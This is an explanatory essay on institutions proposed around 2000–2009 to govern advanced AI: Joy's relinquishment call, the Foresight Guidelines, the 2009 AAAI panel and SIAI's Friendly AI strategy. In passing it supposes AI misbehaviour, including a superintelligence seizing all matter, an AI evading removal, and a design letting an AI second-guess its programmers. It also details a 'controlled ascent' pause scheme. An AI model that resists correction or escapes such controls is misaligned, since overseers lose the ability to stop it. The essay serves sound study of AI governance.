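# Institutions proposed in the early 2000s to manage the risks of advanced AI

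## The early debate about AI risk and the institutions it could draw on

Between about 2000 and 2009, a small group of researchers, futurists and lawyers proposed institutions to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks; writers then also called it machine intelligence, superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nobody had built such a system, and hardly any law anticipated one. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) identified no international regulation of the sale of computers that might become intelligent except intellectual property protection, although the United States barred exports of some militarily significant systems. The proposals ranged from voluntary guidelines and a research charity to a licensing regulator,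 a world inspection agency and an AI that would police dangerous technology.

From here on, "institution" means a lasting arrangement with an assigned task: an agency, a treaty body, a review board, a research institute or a professional code. An institution can serve any of five functions.

- Producing knowledge: a research institute studies how an AI's goals could go wrong.
- Setting standards: the Codex Alimentarius, a joint venture of two United Nations agencies, issues voluntary safety guidelines for trade in food.
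- Inspecting: officials of the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons.
- Enforcing: the UN Security Council imposes sanctions on a state that defies inspectors.
- Building the AI itself: a government project develops the technology before anyone else can, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

### The people and their venues

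Many of the authors knew one another from mailing lists. The Extropians list opened in 1991 for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline posted on the forum LessWrong in 2012, the list hosted hundreds of discussions whose ideas later appeared in published work by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In September 1998 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge joined the list for a two-week discussion of the Singularity, a term he had popularized for the point at which smarter-than-human minds begin to drive events. Only eight people wrote the fifteen messages in a selection from that discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

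The other list was Yudkowsky's SL4, where much of the early argument over AI risk took place. The name stands for "shock level four", the highest level on his scale of how startling an idea about the future is.

The offline meeting place was the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded in 1986 to prepare for molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom. People who worried about AI also went to its gatherings. In 2001 the institute's news page carried an item from Yudkowsky, one of its senior associates, inviting comment on a draft about "Friendly AI", his term for an AI whose own goals are benevolent and remain benevolent as it improves itself.

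The draft came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a research charity created in July 2000, according to Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues at SIAI later described its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines able to improve themselves do so repeatedly. Policy was a minor concern for SIAI at first. Yudkowsky (2001) announced the draft to the Extropians in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* and gave its length as 740 kilobytes; the policy chapter took up 34 of them.

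The group published little in formal venues. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which gave the group its central concept, appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a small online journal founded in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. None of the group's venues carried much weight with academic AI researchers. Burden (2023), in a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, calls most thinking about human-level AI before the millennium "extremely speculative", and Bostrom himself remarked that people had done little systematic work on the gravest dangers.

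### One debate about several technologies

Writers usually discussed AI alongside other technologies. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* that grouped it with genetic engineering and nanotechnology and called for giving up the most dangerous research in all three. Military analysts made the same link. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a Foresight conference in the late 1990s, argued that either self-replicating factories or arms production fully automated by advanced AI would make a confrontation between equal powers unstable, because whoever began rearming first would gain the advantage and so nobody could risk waiting.

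Bostrom proposed a common way to classify such dangers, by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). He called the global, terminal kind existential risks, where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not qualify, because humanity as a whole could recover. The first atomic test does, because some physicists had feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Although the fear was baseless, a decision has to rest on the odds as people see them when they decide.

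Societies learned to handle epidemics and industrial accidents through trial and error. They cannot learn to prevent human extinction this way, so an institution meant to prevent it has to work before the first disaster.

Bostrom also ranked the ways intelligent life might end suddenly, though he offered the order as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and all-out nuclear war second. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, just ahead of an engineered virus. In his example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. He thought it misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, but called the figure his subjective opinion.

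Considering the technologies together changed which policies seemed safe, because delaying one might let a more dangerous one arrive first. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, illustrated this with invented numbers after another Extropian asked AI developers to "just hold the horses until we're ready". In his example, one policy gives a 1 per cent chance of escaping all existential risk and a 99 per cent chance of facing a 60 per cent risk, for a total risk of 59.4 per cent. The other policy accepts a certain risk of 20 per cent, about a third as much. He argued that people who cannot bear any existential risk will still choose the first policy. The comparison applies to AI only if someone can defend the probabilities. Yudkowsky justified the high figure by arguing that delay would leave AI or nanotechnology to secret projects. He wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology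 because success with Friendly AI would help more with nanotechnology than the reverse.

### What the authors assumed about the technology

Most of the forecasts relied on Moore's law, which strictly is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Hughes used a looser version in which computing power doubles every 18 months, or about a hundredfold in a decade. On that trend, he expected desktop computers to match the neural complexity of the human brain within about ten years. Whether they would have minds depended, in his view, on whether self-awareness emerges from complex information processing. Either way, the trend complicated regulation, because a computer powerful enough to attract an inspector's attention one year would be an ordinary office machine a few years later.

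Joy thought self-replication set the new technologies apart from older weapons. Hughes illustrated the point with guns, which cannot make more guns. Hughes cited an estimate by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that runaway replicators could consume the Earth's biomass in about a week, but also Freitas's finding that they would more likely run out of resources, burn up or spread slowly enough for people to respond. Bostrom worried more about malicious use than accidents. A destructive replicator seemed much easier to design than a worldwide defence against one, so safety would probably depend for a time on keeping the technology away from people who would misuse it.

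The debate also concerned how fast AI would advance. In *Singularity*, posted to the Extropians list in 1998, Vinge divided the future for planning purposes into no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human to far superhuman ability within hours or days; in a soft takeoff, this takes years. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* gives two reasons why takeoff might be soft: the learning algorithm may demand more than the hardware can deliver, or the AI may need feedback from the physical world, which takes time to arrive. At the other extreme, a list member described to Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: singularity logic loop*, a scenario in which the AI writes all the software it needs in the last few minutes before the Singularity, with no human guidance. Nobody had a self-improving program to measure, so the dispute relied on analogy and argument. Speed mattered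 for institutions because a soft takeoff would leave time to pass a law, see it fail and amend it, while a hard takeoff would leave only the safeguards already in place.

Many on the lists also believed that a handful of people with modest hardware might build advanced AI. SIAI's existence rested on that hope, and the same belief made people fear secret projects. Gubrud disagreed with the equivalent view of nanotechnology. He thought it foolish to expect a small team to develop molecular manufacturing in the near term, because a serious effort would cost billions of dollars, and more the earlier a country tried. But nanotechnology needs laboratories, while a program can in principle be written on any available computer. An agency would have to watch every competent programmer if small teams could build advanced AI, but only a few rich and easily found builders if they could not.

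### Suggestions made before 2000

The idea that AI might need an institution predates the mailing lists. The British statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker, expected machines to start designing better machines. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that there should sooner or later be only one such "oracle", under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, the two machines would presumably decide to merge, which was "a possible route to world government". He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. Eight years later Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, called for a more modest body, an association to deal with the dangers. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, uses archives to reconstruct a conference in June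 1972 at which ten men, most of them from machine intelligence research, spent several days on Lake Como discussing the social implications of their work. They named risks, such as the use of intelligent machines by political megalomaniacs, but put off acting until the technology was further along. Powell considers their claim that it was too early to act disingenuous, and attributes it partly to fear for their funding. Edward Fredkin, whom the Computer History Museum's *Edward Fredkin* ranks among the foremost developers of AI, dismissed the licensing of computers as impractical in the 1970s, because a paper boy would soon be able to afford a powerful one. In 1984 he was trying to bring Western and Soviet-bloc AI researchers together in Bratislava to discuss topics including an international research centre, but he intended the meeting mainly as a reward for Soviet concessions on dissident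 scientists, so it hardly counts as a plan to control AI.

### Models from nuclear weapons and biology

Writers on AI risk in the 2000s had little to build on in their own field, so they looked to other dangerous technologies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check their civil nuclear plants. Hughes credited agencies of this type with the only progress made in controlling technologies that have both peaceful and military uses, but called that progress slight. Inspectors depend on the state they are inspecting to let them in, and the United Nations had failed to put enough pressure on Iraq, Iran or North Korea to make them cooperate. The United States and Russia also refused to accept inspections "anytime, anywhere" in their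 own arms reduction treaties of the early 1990s.

There was also a technical difficulty. Bostrom pointed out that nanotechnology, unlike nuclear weapons, does not require rare isotopes or large, recognisable factories. The same would be true of AI if a small team could build it on ordinary computers.

The Biological Weapons Convention showed that states can evade a ban that has no inspectors. In force since 1975, it has no machinery for investigating or punishing breaches. After the United States signed it in 1972, the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their weapons programmes. Governments began talks in the 1990s on adding spot checks of biodefence laboratories. By Hughes's account, the talks were difficult because developing countries wanted help acquiring peaceful biotechnology in return, and the Bush administration wanted to protect American firms' trade secrets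 and keep its own biodefence research secret. The administration withdrew from the talks in 2001. An AI inspectorate would probably face the same objections, since a laboratory's code is a commercial secret and possibly a military one.

Biologists had also tried governing themselves. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do about recombinant DNA, then a new technique for splicing genes from one organism into another. The year before, leading researchers had called for a pause in the riskiest experiments. The participants agreed to lift most of the pause and to match the strictness of containment to the estimated danger of each experiment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along those lines and made them a condition of its grants. Because the guidelines were enforced through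 grants, they did not bind companies that worked with private money, and a programmer without a grant could have ignored a similar code for AI without penalty.

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs for about $2 billion, was an example of a state developing a dangerous technology in order to have it first. It also involved an early attempt to set a limit on existential risk. Hughes recounts that when the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility of igniting the atmosphere, Arthur Compton proposed that it would be better to lose the war to the Nazis than to accept a chance of three in a million or more. The team then concluded that ignition was impossible and went ahead, with no outside body to check the calculation. Gubrud doubted that a similar race to develop molecular manufacturing would provide much security. He thought the winning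 country would lead by a few years at most, and would have to decide in that time whether to use its advantage to stop any rival from catching up. He considered even that lead unlikely and favoured arms control with verification instead, though he expected it to collapse if states kept threatening one another with force.

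## Giving up the technology, or trusting the profession to restrain itself

Bill Joy also took arms control as his model, but he wanted it to cover research as well as weapons. In his *Wired* essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he called giving up the most dangerous research "relinquishment", and he treated AI as part of robotics. Other technologists thought that no ban could hold and that researchers should bind themselves through a professional code instead. Either scheme can work among people who agree with it, but both would struggle with a laboratory that declines to take part.

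### Joy's argument

Joy had written widely used Unix software and helped design Sun's microprocessors, and had never felt that he was working on an intelligent machine. He changed his mind after a physicist told him in 1999 that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy had expected chips to reach physical limits in about 2010, but now concluded that computing power could keep growing for another 30 years. Doubling every 18 months over that period gives the roughly millionfold increase he predicted for 2030. He thought such machines could support human-level intelligence, and that from there it would be a small step to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself.

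Joy feared self-replication because an organism or machine that copies itself can keep multiplying after its makers lose control of it. He also expected far more people to be able to cause such a disaster, since the new technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would require only knowledge. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were developing these technologies for profit, and he thought there was no profit in publicising the dangers.

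Self-replication explains the danger of an engineered plague better than the danger of AI. Joy knew from his work on networks that programs could already copy themselves out of control, and wrote that at worst this disabled a machine or a network. He feared intelligent robots mainly as competitors to humans. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robotic industries in a completely free market to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Self-replication would speed this up, but a modest number of very capable machines might also price humans out.

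Joy considered two other responses and rejected both. The first was moving into space, which would abandon most of humanity, and the danger might follow the emigrants. The second was a shield of defensive nanomachines, which Drexler had proposed as a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that the shield could attack the biosphere, just as an immune system can attack the body. He thought shields against robots and engineered organisms would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop.

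Joy wrote of limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", but named no experiment, capability or size of computer that people should relinquish, so an ordinary AI researcher could not have told from the essay whether to stop work. His later remarks did not settle the question. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, cites reports that Joy qualified his call in October 2000. By February 2001 he was suggesting that science might have to stop manipulating genes, even if that meant losing a therapy that could save a child.

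### Treaties, verification and an oath

Joy's favourite precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. He explained that the weapons took enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy, so the United States would have been creating threats to itself. He saw the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 as writing the same decision into law. This reasoning applies fairly well to AI, since a program takes much effort to write and almost none to copy. The political comparison is weaker, because a government can close a weapons programme without putting an industry out of business, whereas Joy himself expected the new technologies to be extremely lucrative.

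Joy also described the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a postwar American plan for states to hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. It led to the Baruch Plan, which the United States submitted to the United Nations in June 1946 but the UN never adopted. Joy regretted the lost opportunity but did not propose an equivalent agency for AI.

Joy thought verification gets harder the more forbidden work resembles permitted work. Nuclear weapons had been fairly easy to monitor because tests are conspicuous and instruments can detect radioactivity, but genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide neatly into civilian and military uses. He therefore wanted a verification regime similar to the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, covering cyberspace as well as physical sites. Companies would have to open their work to scrutiny, presumably in return for new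 forms of intellectual property protection. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

The weak point of Joy's proposal is its model, the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention had no inspectors, so the inspection regime he hoped to enlarge did not exist. The Chemical Weapons Convention would have been a better model because it has a permanent agency that inspects declared plants.

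Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strict code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations "even at high personal cost". He was following Hans Bethe, a senior veteran of the Manhattan Project, who had urged all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. The oath was partly a means of inspection, since colleagues learn things that a visiting official does not. But Joy did not say who would receive reports, who would protect whistleblowers or what would happen to their employers. His one concrete step toward an institution was to suggest that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the subject alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences. Scientists had met at these conferences since 1957 to discuss arms control, and such meetings can produce knowledge and proposals but have no means of inspection.

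### Two replies to Joy

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, accepted that the dangers were real but thought Joy had overlooked most of what slows a technology down. John Seely Brown was chief scientist at Xerox, and he and Paul Duguid also wrote a book about the social side of information. They accused Joy of tunnel vision, of extending a technical trend while ignoring the society around it. They cited a physicist who predicted in 1940 that uranium would soon heat homes and power cars. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Brown and Duguid attributed such failures to technical problems, costs, protest and regulation, which the forecasts had left out.

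Brown and Duguid's recent example was genetically modified food. In the late 1990s its advance looked unstoppable, but within a few years consumers, activists and regulators had checked it. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with contaminated crops. Brown and Duguid thought that society could restrain replicators too, because replicators depend on their surroundings for energy and materials, and people can change those surroundings, as they did with sanitary codes against disease. They also warned that exaggerated fears do harm, as when Malthus's forecast that population would outrun food helped to justify the repressive Poor Laws of nineteenth-century Britain.

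The StarLink case shows that public pressure can punish a company that has something to sell. Such pressure would have less effect on a research project with no product, and the maize had already spread by the time the costs reached Aventis. Brown and Duguid doubted the threat from robots partly because computers were almost as far as ever from the linguistic competence and common sense of a five-year-old. They added that experts at a robotics conference in 2000, asked to rate from zero to five whether robots would eventually displace human beings, had settled on zero. AI systems now converse fluently on most subjects, so the comparison with a child is no longer very reassuring.

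Brown and Duguid called for "radically new institutions" and wanted people to put as much energy into inventing them as into the technology. Americans had done something similar in the early twentieth century, when they responded to industrialisation with antitrust law and many new associations, and again when they set up agencies for nuclear power. Brown and Duguid did not describe the institution that AI would need.

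The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, objected to the breadth of Joy's remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he argued that nanotechnology results from a general trend toward smaller parts, which thousands of laboratories pursue for different reasons, so no one could cancel it like a single project. Giving up a whole field would deny treatments to the sick and drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise. Hughes likewise thought a global ban politically impossible, and Yudkowsky expected delay to favour secret projects.

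Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up specific dangerous designs and keep the rest of the field. His examples included bans on machines that can replicate in the natural environment and on replicators that carry their own instructions. In what the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the broadcast architecture, each machine has to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so whoever runs the server can stop the copying by ceasing to transmit. Kurzweil also wanted regulators to oversee the work and police to use computers for surveillance, which made his position much less libertarian than a plain defence of progress.

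Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that such measures could work. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated that defences had kept the damage to well under 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers. Most viruses, however, are crude programs that do not adapt to the people fighting them, whereas an AI trying to avoid removal would. His examples of fine-grained rules also all concerned physical replicators, not AI.

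A narrow ban is easier to live with than a broad one, but someone still has to decide what it covers. Reynolds, a law professor, examined this problem for nanotechnology. A ban on only the final device, an "assembler" that builds things atom by atom, would let researchers lawfully do nearly all the preparatory work and finish in secret. A ban on everything that might lead to an assembler would cover chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology, and officials would have to approve a vast amount of harmless research in advance. The choice is harder for AI, because the methods that might lead to a dangerous system are also the methods of ordinary computer science.

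### The Foresight Guidelines

Kurzweil took his first example of a fine-grained rule from the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had begun drafting them in February 1999 at a workshop in Monterey, California, whose participants included Drexler, Merkle and Reynolds. According to Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), the drafters were still debating whether the text was ready when Joy's essay appeared. The Foresight Institute invited Joy to a discussion in May 2000, where he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. It announced the first public version on 14 June in a press release, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology*.

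The Guidelines were a serious attempt to write a professional code for a technology that did not yet exist, though they did not cover AI. The central design rule in version 3.7 was that an artificial replicator must not be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A designer could meet this rule by making the device depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, so that an escaped device would stop working.

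Another rule was meant to prevent replicating devices from evolving. Any device that carried its own blueprint had to keep it encrypted in such a way that a single copying error would scramble it. A small error in a living cell's DNA usually gives a slightly different organism, and some of these variants thrive, but a device with a scrambled blueprint cannot build anything, so natural selection has no variants to work on. Replicating systems were also to generate audit trails so that investigators could trace where a device had come from.

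Some of these ideas have obvious counterparts in software, such as logs, expiry dates and permission from a central server. The "vitamin" does not, because a program's natural environment is a computer, and computers are everywhere. A deeper difference is that the nanotechnology industry could give up its most dangerous design without losing much. Jacobstein, who led the later revisions, cited work by Drexler and Chris Phoenix showing that nanotechnology could manufacture goods without any free-living replicators. A comparable sacrifice is much harder to find for AI, because the general problem-solving ability that people fear is also what they want to buy.

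The Guidelines addressed companies, governments and individuals. Developers were to restrict the tools of molecular manufacturing, wherever possible, to responsible parties that had agreed to the rules, but anyone could buy finished products that complied. Those who refused the rules were to face, "if possible", a competitive disadvantage in access to intellectual property, technology and markets. Insurers might give discounts to organisations that certified their compliance. The Guidelines left misuse to the ordinary law of liability and, where appropriate, to criminal prosecution. They assigned nobody to decide who counted as responsible or to organise the exclusion of those who did not. According to the text, later versions might introduce certified laboratories, random inspections and stiff penalties. Reynolds fairly described the text as guidelines for formulating regulations rather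 than regulations.

The drafters based their confidence on the American guidelines for recombinant DNA. Private companies had submitted their experiments for review even though the guidelines did not bind them. Reynolds added that standard licensing contracts called for compliance. This is good evidence that a code can spread beyond the people it binds. But the companies were joining a review system that a government agency already ran and paid for, and nanotechnology had no such agency.

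The participants as a group endorsed no treaty. They argued that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it. Reynolds raised the figure to 99.999 per cent and drew the same conclusion. The percentages are illustrative, and the argument holds only if the evaders can finish the work alone. A ban that deprived them of most of the funding, skilled people and published research would at least slow them down, perhaps by decades if the project was large.

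The Guidelines were never enforced as originally envisaged. Organisations that funded nanotechnology were supposed to endorse and adopt them. By the sixth version, in April 2006, Jacobstein had recast them as scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments graded their own compliance from 0 to 5. He acknowledged that the Guidelines had struggled to gain acceptance because they openly discussed long-term risks and the possible regulation of industry.

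### The AAAI panel

AI researchers took up the subject themselves in 2008. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Margaret Boden, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, but not Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Hughes. The panel's remit was wide enough to have produced an institution. AAAI asked it to consider machines that match or surpass human intelligence, as well as the value of research guidelines and of policies that might constrain autonomous systems.

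After several months of discussion by email and phone, members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, the site of the biologists' 1975 conference. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they chose the site mainly because it is "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also wanted to evoke the biologists' sense of social responsibility, but insisted that the parallel ended there. The biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI was advancing steadily and many of its researchers found the pace disappointing.

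The panel worked in three subgroups. The first, on pace, concerns and control, examined the fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines. The second looked at shorter-term problems, including privacy, systems that cannot explain their reasoning, and malicious software that learns about its victims. The third considered ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly and unforeseen decision.

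The panel was sceptical overall that there would be an intelligence explosion or a "coming singularity", or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. It still saw value in research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems, to reduce surprises. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely and work out how likely its different forms were. The subgroup also suggested telling people outside the field that the radical outcomes were unlikely, and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

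Horvitz and Selman did not give that explanation in their report, nor did they estimate the probability or present the arguments behind the scepticism. Readers therefore have only the panellists' considerable standing to rely on. The advice to reassure the public also fits poorly with the admission that the central concept still needed a definition.

The panel recommended research, outreach and the involvement of ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars. It did not recommend an agency, a review board or a code of conduct. Horvitz and Selman called their report interim, and it was still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* when a book reprinted it in 2012. In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled the general feeling that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field seemed alarmist. Five years on, he wrote, a good fraction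 of AI researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machine perception was starting to work. The panel did eventually lead to a lasting institution, a long-running research programme that Horvitz (2014) traced back to it in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. The programme has no authority over anyone's laboratory.

### A laboratory that declines

Suppose twenty programmers with a private backer set out to build a self-improving AI on ordinary computers, and refuse to join any scheme of restraint. The AAAI panel had not proposed any such scheme.

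To enforce Joy's plan, someone would first have to find the twenty programmers. Reynolds thought detection was nearly hopeless even for nanotechnology, because the main tools were computers and microscopes that laboratories often built themselves. The programmers would be even harder to spot, since their office would look like any other software company's. One of them might talk, since twenty people is a lot to keep quiet, but people who join such a project probably already approve of it. If someone did talk, a government with a relinquishment law could close the office, but the treaty would give nobody a right to enter if the country had not signed it. The transhumanist philosopher Max More asked in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group in the world. He argued that adding coercion would turn a utopian fantasy into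 a "frightening dystopia".

A code like the Foresight Guidelines would cut the programmers off from other developers' patents, tools and customers. This would hurt a company that needed specialised equipment or had to bring a product to market, but would have little effect on a group that already had its computers and money. Informal pressure might affect such a group more. Brown and Duguid observed that laboratories compete and cooperate so closely that their staff constantly watch one another's work. Reynolds thought that a strong professional culture creates many unofficial "regulators", who notice misconduct that officials would miss. The programmers will have trained and worked with others in the profession, who might well learn of the project before any government did. Those people could shame the programmers and refuse to hire them afterwards, but could not make them stop.

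The two approaches differ most if the programmers succeed. Under relinquishment, everyone who complied has little to respond with because they have stopped the relevant research. Laboratories that followed a code have kept working and may be able to build a defence, which is the main reason Reynolds and the Foresight group preferred a code. Joy would have replied that the defence is as dangerous as the attack and would arrive too late. A code would also lose its advantage in a hard takeoff, because the other laboratories would have no time to catch up.

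## The Singularity Institute: a research charity instead of a regulator

In a hard takeoff, the laboratory that finishes first decides the outcome, whatever codes of conduct the others have signed. Yudkowsky and his supporters concluded that a careful group should try to finish first. Their organization, SIAI, had no authority over anyone. It was a public charity under American tax law, so donors could deduct their gifts.

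*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described SIAI's strategy, which was to run its own Friendly AI project, develop the theory behind it, and try to persuade other AI projects to adopt that theory. Of the five functions, SIAI was to produce knowledge, set standards and build the AI. It deliberately left out inspection and enforcement, and the sixth chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, "Policy Implications", explains why.

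### What other projects were supposed to adopt

Yudkowsky assumed that a self-improving AI might soon be far more intelligent than its makers. Safeguards that depended on the AI being stupid or believing something false would then fail, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force either. Most people who discussed the problem at the time talked about controlling AIs, often with rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Yudkowsky called this the "adversarial attitude". He believed that "you've already lost" if an AI stops wanting to be Friendly, so he wanted safety to come from the AI's own goals.

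With one of his design features, "external reference semantics", the AI treats what its programmers tell it about its goals as evidence of what those goals should be, so it can later correct their mistakes. With another, "causal validity semantics", the AI also models the process that created it, including its programmers' intentions, and looks for errors in that process.

Yudkowsky also designed a way to pause the AI's self-improvement, the "controlled ascent". It resembles an inspection regime in which the AI itself has to call the inspectors. A counter records how many improvements the AI has made to itself without programmers watching. In his example, the AI values further growth at +1,000 until the counter passes 50,000. The value then drops to −100, so the AI stops any work whose only purpose is growth and calls the programmers. If the count still reaches 51,000, the value falls to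 −10,000 and the AI goes into stasis until they arrive.

SIAI put its advice to developers separately in the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, with *Creating Friendly AI* as background. The Guidelines included features that projects might need to adopt early to keep their systems compatible with later safety work. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected that they did not define words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", and so left the meaning to the programmers or to the AI. A conscientious developer could try to follow such guidelines, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether she had.

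### The case against waiting

Yudkowsky began his policy chapter by claiming that society never stands still, so people can only choose which changes come first. In March 2001 a single chip performed about a billion operations per second, and he expected computers to keep getting faster. He argued that better hardware lets less able researchers build an AI, because they can use brute force where they lack understanding. It does not obviously help anyone make the AI Friendly, which is a problem of design. The skill needed to build an AI would therefore keep falling while the skill needed to make it safe stayed the same, and eventually people who could not make an AI safe would be able to build one. He thought someone with a computer a thousand times as powerful as a human brain might even create an AI by accident.

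This is a good argument against letting hardware run ahead of theory, but a weaker one against delay in general, because knowledge accumulates. A safety theory that only a genius could invent in 2001 might be in textbooks by 2030, and an ordinary researcher could then apply it. Yudkowsky himself distinguished the intelligence needed to invent such a theory from the intelligence needed to apply it. Waiting would help if people could slow the growth of computing while theorists kept working, but he thought they could not slow it.

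He also estimated that a project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a careless competitor would gain little by skipping it. He based this prediction on his own theory, since nobody had built either part. He acknowledged that it would fail if computers became powerful enough to evolve an AI by trial and error. Teaching Friendliness would then be most of the work, and a project that skipped it would win. He wrote that humanity might survive with ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

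The controlled ascent has a similar weakness. Yudkowsky wanted it to take little time compared with the differences in speed between projects, so that a careless project could not overtake a careful one. In a close race, even the most careful project would have to cut its safety margin. A regulator, unlike a charity, could in principle impose the same pause on everyone.

### What a legislature would write

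Yudkowsky did not want Congress to pass anyone's text into law, including his own. Every proposal he had heard for a compulsory feature made it "unbreakable", "nonremovable" or otherwise absolute, and he expected this to appeal to committees. He thought lawmakers would see most of his design as loopholes, because it allows the AI to rewrite its own code and to doubt what its programmers say. They would probably require something like Asimov laws that the AI cannot override. He considered such laws unworkable, and requiring them would force the better projects to use a worse design.

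Yudkowsky had no AI legislation to cite, and the recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976 are a counterexample because they contained nothing like an Asimov law. But biologists had largely worked out those rules themselves, and they agreed fairly well about what might go wrong. AI researchers had no such agreement in 2001, so a law passed then might well have been as bad as he feared.

He also thought that making any theory official would slow its improvement, because people would fight over it with political influence instead of arguments. His own work supports this view, since a statute based on his 2001 text would have enforced a definition of Friendliness that he revised within three years, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). He joked that the revision should not become "dreadfully obsolete" until he had an unexpected insight in late June, and then added that the insight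 had taken two days.

Yudkowsky's most careful objection concerned verification. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a nanotechnology company has encrypted a replicator's blueprint, as the Foresight Guidelines recommended, and with more effort could check whether an AI project uses external reference semantics. But Yudkowsky saw no way to check whether the programmers had avoided rationalising when explaining their values to the AI. He compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code divided into self-contained parts. Someone who does not understand the idea will write code that looks modular but probably isn't. He did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and still let a court objectively verify compliance.

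Few safety laws meet that standard. Aircraft certification makes crashes rarer without ruling them out. An imperfect rule for AI might likewise reduce the risk of disaster, even if the remaining risk is large. The argument is therefore strong against relying on law alone but much weaker against having any law. Yudkowsky could rightly reply that a bad design rule does active harm, but that objection does not apply to a law that leaves the design alone and requires a developer to publish its safety plan or let outsiders test the system.

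He preferred informal pressure to formal requirements. Knowledgeable people would look at a project as a whole and use their own judgment about how well it was doing, with lists of features and test problems as aids. This required the project to let them examine it, and SIAI had no way to force a project to do so.

### Whether the best researchers would be the safest

Yudkowsky expected the leading projects to attract the most capable people in the field, and he thought those people had the best chance of getting Friendliness right. He thought this already worked in favour of safety, and much of his case for doing without a regulator depends on it.

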